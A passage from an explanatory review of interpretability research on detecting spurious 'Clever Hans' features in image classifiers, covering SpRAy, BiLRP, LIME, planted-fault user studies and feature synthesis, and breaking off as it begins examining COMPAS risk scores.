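Comparing scores can also mislead. Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse pictures into those with hurdles and those without, and both classifiers appeared to depend on hurdles. But the network's maps highlighted jumping horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front, as a tall, narrow shape, which could explain the difference in scores. Editing the hurdles out of some pictures would be a more direct test. Without the maps, an auditor who relied on the split would probably have wrongly concluded that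 the network depended on hurdles.

### Watermarks, mannequins and plasters

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures. Inspecting the eigenvalues of each class by hand would take too long at that scale, so they ranked the classes by a separability score, which is high if the maps within each group are alike and the groups lie far apart. They examined VGG-16, a standard network, using trained weights from a public library. They had not built the model, so their position was closer to an auditor's, although, unlike most auditors, they had both the weights and the data.

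The analysis found several naturally occurring faults. Some maps for "garbage truck" showed strong relevance on a watermark in the corner of the picture. For "stole", a kind of shawl, one group of maps showed relevance on the heads of mannequins. Pictures of cartons had a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle and another in Latin letters at the bottom right. The "laptop" class contained many nearly identical pictures of a computer-generated laptop, seen from one angle with different designs on its lid. Pictures of mountain bikes often had a grey border.

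The class "swimming trunks" shows why a person has to look at the groups. The two groups that stood out most contained ordinary pictures of trunks. Only the third had maps that placed relevance on men's bare upper bodies, which are common in pictures of trunks but should not identify them. An automatic rule that reported the most unusual group as the fault would have picked the wrong group.

Anders and colleagues tested the ranking by inspecting the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judging for themselves which contained a suspicious feature. A high score strongly indicated one, but they also found occasional suspicious features in the lowest-scoring group. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding which classes to inspect first, but a low score is not a safe reason to skip one.

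They also measured how much some of the features mattered. They pasted each one into every validation picture from 100 classes and tested a copy of the network that they had trained a little further on unaltered pictures. Accuracy collapsed when they added the cut lines of a jigsaw puzzle, and it fell clearly with the Chinese characters. The garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, which they call somewhat surprising. The map may still have been right about the trucks, because pasting tests whether a watermark can make other objects look like garbage trucks, not whether the network needs it to recognise a real one. But an auditor who had reported the watermark as a serious fault from the map alone would have had trouble defending the claim.

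For comparison, Anders and colleagues tested a method that uses no explanations and looks instead for pictures that produce internal activations unlike those of the rest of their class. They planted a small grey patch in a collection of tiny photographs in two ways. In the first version, they put the patch on pictures from other classes and relabelled them "airplane". The method found these perfectly, since a relabelled frog doesn't resemble an aeroplane. In the second, they put the patch on a quarter of the real aeroplanes and left the labels alone, which produces the conditions for a Clever Hans fault. The method did barely better than chance at finding these, because they still resembled the other aeroplanes.

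They tested SpRAy on a different planted fault, so the two methods can't be compared directly. For each of the ten digits, they coloured a fifth of its handwritten examples and trained a separate network on the result. SpRAy clearly separated coloured from plain digits in six of the ten networks. Some of the other networks had barely learned to use the colour, so SpRAy had little to find. The network for the digit 8 had learned to use it and often misclassified other coloured digits as 8s, but SpRAy did not reveal this.

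A later method is good at detecting a fault that researchers already know about. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) splits each relevance map into several components, one of which responds to the Chinese characters on the cartons. When a picture in which the network relies on the characters is compared with one in which it doesn't, this component has a higher value for the first about 91% of the time.

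Anders and colleagues also worked with ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, in which they name coloured plasters as a spurious feature. Like surgical ink, a plaster beside a mole is easy to see, but seeing it does not show whether a classifier uses it. Testing this is harder than with a watermark because plasters vary in colour, shape and position, so no single patch of pixels represents them all. The researchers instead added a direction representing plasters to the network's internal activations, which requires white-box access. A clinic without that access would need before-and-after photographs, as with ink.

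### Faults inherited from a foundation model

In all these cases, a model learned a spurious feature from the labelled pictures its developers trained it on. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model that someone else trained on a broad collection of data, and add a small classifier. They can test the classifier thoroughly, but they usually had no part in training the foundation model. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined several such models and comes closest to the situation in the debugging argument.

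The models learn without class labels. Each turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. The similarity of two pictures is usually measured by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their representations and adding up the products. Without a classifier, there is no "horse" score for LRP to divide, so Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which extends LRP to divide the similarity of two pictures among pairs of features, one from each picture.

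Suppose a model describes a chest x-ray with two numbers, one for printed text and one for the state of the lungs. X-ray A has the values 3 and 1, and x-ray B has 2 and 1, so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the first number comes entirely from a printed label in each x-ray, BiLRP gives 6 to the pair of labels and 1 to the pair of lungs. If A's 3 instead came from two labels, 2 from one and 1 from the other, BiLRP would give 4 and 2 to the pairs they form with the label in B. For *K* numbers in the representation, the general formula is

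BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(*x*)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(*x*′)), with *k* from 1 to *K*.

Φₖ(*x*) is the *k*-th number in the representation of picture *x*. The formula computes an ordinary relevance map of that number for each picture, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one map by every entry of the other. This produces so many pairs that the researchers combine pixels into patches and show only the strongest connections.

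### Text on chest x-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a published model that other researchers had trained on medical images and their captions. The model represented x-rays from different COVID-19 patients as similar, but this similarity came largely from text and other annotations printed on the images, and little of it came from the lungs.

To see how this would affect a diagnostic tool, they trained a small classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19. They combined 2,597 older x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative, with 535 from a public GitHub collection that contained both positive and negative cases. This imitated the early pandemic, when positive images were scarce. Because 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH and every positive one came from GitHub, the source of an x-ray predicted the diagnosis.

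On the test set, the classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) of 88.6%, but a program could have scored 82% using only the source of each image. The set had 70 positive x-rays, all from GitHub, and 70 negative ones, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub. Labeling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would get all the positives and 45 of the 70 negatives right.

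The two sources gave very different results. The classifier made no errors on the NIH images. On the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the people who didn't have it. That rate comes from ten errors in 25 images, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%, but even the lower end would be a serious problem in a clinic. The NIH images have similar markings in the upper right corner, and relevance maps suggest that the classifier treated these as evidence against COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub lack the markings, which would make the classifier more likely to label them positive.

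The researchers exposed the gap in accuracy without any explanation method, simply by scoring the two sources separately. They acknowledge this but point out that someone who didn't know the sources, or didn't think to separate them, could easily have missed the gap. BiLRP needed neither the sources nor the diagnoses. It also located the problem in PubMedCLIP, whereas the separate scores could not show whether the foundation model or the new classifier was responsible. The explanation's main benefit for a hospital with good records was therefore to diagnose the fault, while a hospital without them might have needed it to find the fault at all.

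PubMedCLIP already relied on text before Kauffmann and colleagues downloaded it. The error rate, however, was partly due to their data mixture, which they had designed to tie source to diagnosis. A hospital that drew its positive and negative images from the same places might use the same foundation model and have a much lower error rate.

### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

The researchers then downloaded three general-purpose image models, CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. On top of each, they used ImageNet pictures to train two simple classifiers, one for eight kinds of truck and one for sixteen kinds of fish. BiLRP indicated that CLIP's similarity score for two garbage trucks relied on a printed logo, while the scores from SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the truck. For pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

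Kauffmann and colleagues tested these findings by adding a logo to every truck picture and, separately, by keeping only the fish pictures that contained people and rebalancing the classes. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary network trained with labels. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people only |
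|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

In the truck results, CLIP lost 4.5 points and none of the other models lost more than 0.6, so the BiLRP maps had correctly identified the one model whose predictions a logo would disrupt. The small loss for the network trained with labels also agrees with Anders and colleagues, who found that adding the garbage-truck watermark to other pictures hardly affected VGG-16.

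The fish results are less clear. The network trained with labels also lost 2 points, which suggests that pictures with people in them are harder. BarlowTwins lost 5.5 points more than that network, SimCLR 1.6 more and CLIP 0.7 more. The maps indicated that all three models responded to people, but on this evidence, doing so substantially harmed only BarlowTwins's performance.

The truck test was easy to run, since anyone can paste a logo onto a picture and query a classifier again. But a great many other tests would have been just as easy, and BiLRP gave the researchers a reason to choose this one. They attribute the faults more to the way the models learn than to the pictures. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to give similar representations to two random crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text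 or a face in the picture often helps. If this explanation is right, more data of the same kind would not necessarily remove the faults.

### Faults in factory inspection

The same study looked at anomaly detection, another task in which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports Clever Hans faults. An anomaly detector for a factory learns from pictures of defect-free products and flags products that look different. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple one that measures how far a picture is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. They selected five product types on which it worked well, and it missed only 4% of the defects in those.

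The detector's relevance maps mostly highlighted the defects, but some relevance lay on the empty background. The researchers divided the maps further into coarse and fine detail, and found that the background relevance came from very fine detail unrelated to the product. They then replaced the program that shrinks the pictures with one that also smooths them slightly. This improved the pictures, but the detector now missed 26% of the defects. PatchCore, a more advanced detector by other researchers, also got worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

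A routine check would have caught this fault. An engineer who changes how a system processes its pictures can be expected to test it again, and the drop in performance would be obvious. This case therefore supports the debugging argument less than the x-rays do, although the explanation method did reveal the weakness before the change and show where it came from.

### Who inherits the fault

A fault in a foundation model can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues note that such a fault may persist even after it is known, because developers release new versions only occasionally and retraining is expensive. A hospital that builds a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP can retrain the small part it added, but the underlying representation will still respond to printed text. The hospital did not choose PubMedCLIP's training data, and its own test images may have the same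 annotations as its training images.

These studies are not independent of one another. Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote all three main papers and both helped develop LRP. They and their colleagues know how to get good results from the method and had an incentive to publish its successes. The edited pictures guard against a published finding being an illusion, but they can't show how often other people use the same maps and find nothing or follow a false lead.

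The hospital in this example could repeat the analysis only because PubMedCLIP's developers had published the model's weights. If it could only query the model, it would first need some other reason to suspect the printed text.

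## LIME and experiments with planted faults

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier, and a hospital that can only query a model can still use it. They demonstrated it on a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, now a popular example of an explanation exposing a fault. In later experiments with planted faults, explanations often helped people confirm a fault they already suspected, but helped much less when they had no suspicion. Someone who suspects a feature can usually test it without an explanation, by changing the feature and querying the model again, so the case for using explanations in debugging depends mainly on faults that nobody suspects.

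### How LIME explains one output

LIME fits a surrogate model to the black box only near one input. It divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes thousands of copies of the input, deleting random words or turning random patches grey in each. The black box scores every copy, and LIME fits a linear model that uses the intact parts to predict the score. Copies that resemble the original count more in the fit. The explanation is the list of weights the linear model gives to the parts.

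Let *f* be the black box, *x* the input, *z* an altered copy and *z*′ a list of ones and zeros recording which parts are on in *z*. LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*),

where the sum runs over all the copies. The squared difference is large where *g* imitates *f* badly. The closeness weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to set a maximum number of parts that may appear in the explanation.

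Suppose a photograph has two parts, a dog and the snow around it, and a classifier gives these scores for "wolf":

| Dog | Snow | Wolf score |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9 |
| off | on | 0.8 |
| on | off | 0.2 |
| off | off | 0.1 |

The linear model 0.1 + 0.1 × dog + 0.7 × snow reproduces all four scores exactly. The explanation therefore gives the dog a weight of 0.1 and the snow 0.7, correctly showing that the classifier relies mainly on snow.

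A linear model does not always fit so well. If the classifier gave 0.9 when dog and snow appeared together and 0.1 otherwise, no linear model could match all four scores. If all the copies counted equally, each part would get a weight of 0.4, and the linear model would predict 0.3 for snow alone, three times the classifier's score. If a copy with one part off counted half as much as the original, and the copy with both off a fifth as much, each part's weight would be 0.56. The explanation would then depend partly on the analyst's choice of σ. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result.

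LIME is unnecessary for an input with two parts, because four queries cover every combination. A photograph with fifty patches has more than a thousand trillion combinations, so LIME estimates the patches' weights from a small sample of them. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one output of Inception, an image classifier from Google.

LIME can attribute a prediction only to the parts of the input it switches off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The model relies on a tint that covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain its predictions.

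### A wolf classifier built to fail

Ribeiro and colleagues made the wolf classifier faulty on purpose. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

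"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning could detect that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

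Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow, so at least 13 of the 15 students who had not named snow at first did so after seeing the explanations.

The experiment shows that people with some training can spot a visible fault in an explanation and trust the model less, but not that LIME can find a fault hidden by good test scores. The classifier's two wrong answers came from photographs in which the snow, or lack of it, pointed to the wrong species. Such cases are missing from the test set when a model has a Clever Hans fault. Twelve students worked out the problem from the answers alone. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the improvement. The students also didn't judge a sound classifier, so the experiment can't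 show how often LIME would have led them to distrust a good model.

Retellings of the wolf experiment tend to leave out that the fault was deliberate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions the wolves alongside the horse classifier's copyright tag as examples of spurious correlations that are common in popular datasets. The horse tags were in a popular dataset, but Ribeiro and colleagues created the link between wolves and snow by picking 20 photographs.

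*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) also used pictures of huskies and wolves, but with a stricter test. Participants studied a biased classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then had to predict its answers on other pictures. Three methods for making relevance maps, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, significantly improved these predictions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also describes the experiments and reports 1,150 participants in total, adds that participants predicted worse with uninformative explanations than with none. The benefit therefore came from the content of the maps and not just from extra attention to the task.

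However, none of the relevance-map methods helped participants understand a classifier's ordinary errors on ImageNet. One method that was among the worst on the wolf task was the best on another task, in which participants had to learn an unfamiliar way of sorting images. Success on the wolf task is therefore a poor guide to which method will work on another fault.

### The newsgroup classifier

The same 2016 paper contains a less famous example that supports the debugging argument better. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of online discussion posts. The classifier was right on 94% of the held-out posts. A LIME explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99%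 of those were in the atheism class. Nobody had planted this pattern. Without the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

To measure the harm, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of them, not much better than guessing. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words, was right on 69.0% of the web pages but did worse than the first on the held-out posts, at 88.6%. Anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would have taken the worse classifier. Online workers who knew a little about religion, but were not machine-learning experts, were generally good at picking the better version by comparing explanations from the two.

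Looking at the model's mistakes would probably not have revealed the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people examined many mistakes on the same collection without noticing its serious problems. They add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers that would fail outside it. Someone with the training data could have found "Posting" by counting words in each class, but LIME revealed it using only queries to the model.

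The fault was also easy to recognise once LIME had listed the words, because even a reader who had never thought about message headers could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. A shaded patch in a photograph is more open to interpretation.

To find a fault, a checker must still see an explanation that contains it. If a feature occurs in a share *q* of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *m* randomly chosen inputs is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. "Posting" occurs in 22% of posts, so a checker who looks at six has a 77% chance of seeing it. For a word in 1% of posts, that chance is 6%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 posts.

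Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed a way to choose which explanations a person sees. The procedure scores each feature's importance by its total weight across all the explanations, then picks a small set of explanations that covers as much importance as possible. If two explanations both list "Posting" and "Host" while a third lists "God", someone with time for two would see the third and one of the other two. The online workers did better with this selection than with random posts. But a rare feature has little total weight, so the procedure may leave it out, much as short surrogates do. Ribeiro and colleagues left selecting images to future work, and SpRAy later approached that problem by grouping relevance maps.

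### Backgrounds, wrong labels and scrambled layers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault to find out which ones explanations would reveal. They tested 15 methods that assign relevance to pixels, including LIME and versions of LRP, the method used in the horse example.

In one test, every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and a network was trained to tell birds from dogs. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the wrong feature. Each explanation map was then scored by its structural similarity to a target that put all the relevance on the background, distributed as in the method's own map of the background alone. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. The scores ranged from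 0.78 to 0.98, with 0.88 for LIME, so the maps did reflect the planted fault.

Other faults barely changed the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues mislabeled a tenth of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like maps from a network trained on the correct labels. When they randomized the weights in a network's top layers, several methods, including a version of LRP, produced almost unchanged maps. An auditor using one of these methods could get a plausible map from a network that no longer worked.

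They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the classifier's answers and one of three kinds of relevance map. They rated how willing they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings with the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers said that the maps of the faulty classifier did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it.

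Participants rejected the classifiers with mislabelled training data or random weights more firmly, mainly because they could see that the breed names were wrong. A classifier with a Clever Hans fault gives few wrong answers on the available pictures, so a tester has to rely on the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people who know dogs may rely on the answers more than people judging an unfamiliar task.

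### Tags, stripes and blur

The researchers in the background test knew which feature they had planted and made maps for pictures that contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tried to remove this advantage. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee x-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

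The experiments used networks trained to estimate age group from hand x-rays, grade arthritis from knee x-rays and identify ten breeds of dog. Each faulty network was trained on images in which one class appeared with a planted signal, either a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

To check that a network used the signal, the researchers added it to pictures that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The score was the share of these pictures that the network then moved to the class linked to the signal. A network counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. For example, if adding a tag made a network classify 870 of 1,000 such x-rays as "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.87 and the network would count as faulty.

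They then used structural similarity to make three comparisons between maps:

- The known-signal measure compares a faulty network's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares maps from a faulty and a sound network for a picture without the signal. A high score is bad, because a checker who sees only such pictures gets no hint of the fault.
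- The false-alarm measure compares maps from a sound and a faulty network for a picture with the signal. A high score is bad, because the sound network's map could make it look faulty.

The table gives the results for hand x-rays. By the paper's rule of thumb, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
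|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted a known tag reasonably well, but none was much use for detecting blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. Blur resembles the sepia tint that LIME fails to reveal, although this study did not test LIME. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it. Guided Backprop showed a known tag best but also had the highest false-alarm score. An auditor who treated a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would therefore wrongly flag some sound networks.

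The paper concludes from the cause-for-concern scores that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. That conclusion fits Guided Backprop, whose maps for sound and faulty networks were very similar. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their maps did change when the network was faulty. But that change would hardly help the engineer, who has no sound network for comparison.

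Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce maps. One of them, concept activation, measures how strongly a class depends on an idea that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The user collects pictures that contain the tag, finds the direction in the network's internal activations that distinguishes them from other pictures, and measures how the class score changes along it. This requires white-box access. When the researchers tested for each planted signal, the method detected the tag and the stripe but not the blur. It is a way to check for a signal the user already suspects, because when the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results gave no sign of the planted signal.

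The other kind ranks the training pictures by their influence on the network's error for a given picture. It revealed the fault if the researchers started from a picture with the signal and noticed the same signal in the top-ranked training pictures. A common quality check for such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the right class. This share rose when the network was faulty, so it could mislead the user.

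With an automatic search for concepts, an auditor might not need to suspect a particular one first. Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of such a method, which cuts pictures into segments and treats each segment as a candidate concept. This step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The 2022 study also tested whether people could use the explanations. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated dog-breed classifiers, with one of three kinds of explanation or none, on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study. The table gives the median ratings.

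| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for participants who were not warned, because none led them to reject the faulty classifiers. For participants who were warned, only concept activation worked, and only for visible signals.

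The medians allow a slightly more favourable reading. Without a warning, participants rated faulty classifiers 3 if they saw maps or concept scores and 4 if they saw no explanation, and the paper reports these results as statistically significant. They still rated sound classifiers 4, so the explanations seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty classifiers. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an auditor with only a vague doubt may well approve the product.

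In another small experiment, *Two4Two* (2021) showed 30 people examples of a classifier's behaviour on computer-generated figures. The researchers had planted two biases, and 43% of participants identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. Most correctly rejected features that the classifier didn't use. The researchers offered these results as a baseline, so a more elaborate explanation would have to help clearly more than half of the participants to be worth using.

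### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They argue that the three similarity measures are hard to interpret, and in their own trial the measures hardly distinguished useless explanations from perfect ones. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for a known signal and 0.996 for cause for concern, while ideal maps scored 1.000 and 0.991.

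They also argue that explanations can contain evidence of a fault even if people fail to see it. To test this, they replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from models not used in its training. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the classifier is always right.

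Cardozo and colleagues planted three kinds of signal: a square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each.

| Pictures and signal | Relevance maps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
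|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Solid shapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Solid shapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Solid shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5. For solid shapes, the second classifier could identify a faulty model almost perfectly from relevance maps of pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes. A person would see nothing obviously wrong in those maps.

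This answers the claim that the explanations contain no evidence, but it doesn't give an auditor a usable method. The second classifier needed explanations from 70 models known to have the same fault. An auditor has one model, doesn't know which fault to reproduce, and often has no training data to build the other 139. The pictures were also much simpler than x-rays. At most, an auditor with data could use the approach to screen for faults common in a particular field.

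Another reply is that participants in these studies looked at only a few explanations at a time, and that the cause-for-concern measure assumes none of the pictures contains the signal. Adebayo and colleagues did not test methods that group hundreds of maps, as SpRAy does. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so ten random maps would have included at least one tagged picture 89% of the time.

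That reply works only if the checker has pictures that contain the signal. The engineer with the knee classifier might receive x-rays only from her own hospital, whose tags look different from those in the training data. The planted tag would then not appear in any of her maps, however many she grouped.

### Making the missing picture

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, studied methods for generating pictures that reveal a fault when the available pictures don't. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, each of which caused a particular wrong answer. Some triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, wherever it appeared in the picture. Others were textures, such as jelly beans or wood grain, and objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada" 30.8%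 of the time. Each trigger appeared in very few training pictures, about one in 3,000 for each patch, and the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

In the first test, 16 relevance-map methods were given an easy version of the task, using pictures that already contained the trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a program that only traces edges. This result is worse than the one for the x-ray tags, and suggests that a map can look sensible just because it follows the outlines in the picture.

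Feature synthesis needs no pictures that contain the trigger. A typical method starts with a random patch and keeps adjusting it to raise the score for one class, such as "cicada". If the classifier associates forks with cicadas, the patch may come to look like a fork. Casper and colleagues produced 100 such pictures with each method, kept the ten that worked best and tested whether people could recognise the trigger from them. Seven existing methods did better than the relevance maps but still left much room for improvement. The best one built its patches with an image generator, which keeps them closer to things people recognise.

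In 2024, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* invited others to beat these results, and a modified version of the best method set a new record. The organisers describe the benchmark as a basic sanity check. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had warned that results from such artificial tests might not carry over to real faults.

Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, which may make planted faults easier to find than natural ones. The horse classifier, by contrast, relied only partly on tags to recognise horses. However, a natural fault often appears in many of the pictures that a checker already has, whereas these experiments often withhold such pictures on purpose. The failures therefore count most heavily against explanations used by an outside auditor without data. But Casper and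 colleagues also observe that interpretability tools have identified previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases, despite all the research on them.

### Work since 2025

More recent methods try to reduce how much the viewer has to guess. *DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures of what a classifier responds to and describes the result in words. It drew attention to the ImageNet class "dog sled", where none of one classifier's five most important features included a sled. This fault arose naturally in a classifier for a standard dataset. The paper also reports a study in which 100 participants judged how well the pictures matched the classifier's attention, but they did not have to find a fault themselves.

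Explanations can also wrongly reassure people. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a user study that tested whether "trust junk" in explanations could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. Online participants reviewed eight profiles of candidates for the American bar exam, with the model's predictions and explanations containing varying amounts of trust junk. As the title indicates, trust junk increased support for the discriminatory model. The study did not use images, but a person checking explanations of an image classifier could be vulnerable to the same effect.

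*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent for the whole search. The agent proposes ways in which a classifier might be biased, runs experiments on pictures and revises its list according to the classifier's confidence scores. This automates the step from a lead to a test, which the clinic with the inked moles had to do itself. The agent is given some leads at the start, because its instructions tell it to consider settings, demographic groups, lighting, camera angles and other spurious features. Experiments of this kind need only pictures and their scores, so a checker with query access could run a similar search without first making a relevance map.

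## Auditing from outside with queries alone

An auditor who can only query a model can still change one input and compare the outputs. Many outsiders can't query the model and have only a list of past cases with its scores. The fourth premise of the debugging argument is that explanations expose hidden faults even under limits like these. COMPAS, the American risk score for defendants, is a useful historical test of that premise. Three groups tried to work out what the score depends on from records alone, and they disagreed.

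### Scores and arrests in Broward County

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment but withheld the calculations as proprietary. The reporters therefore compared the scores with criminal records. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched for new arrests within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as a prediction of higher risk.

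| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher score. Among people with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low one.

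These figures come from counting, so they don't depend on any theory of how COMPAS works, but they also don't show why the rates differ. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *v* the share of its higher scores that proved right, and *t* the share of people with a new arrest who had a higher score. The false-positive rate is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

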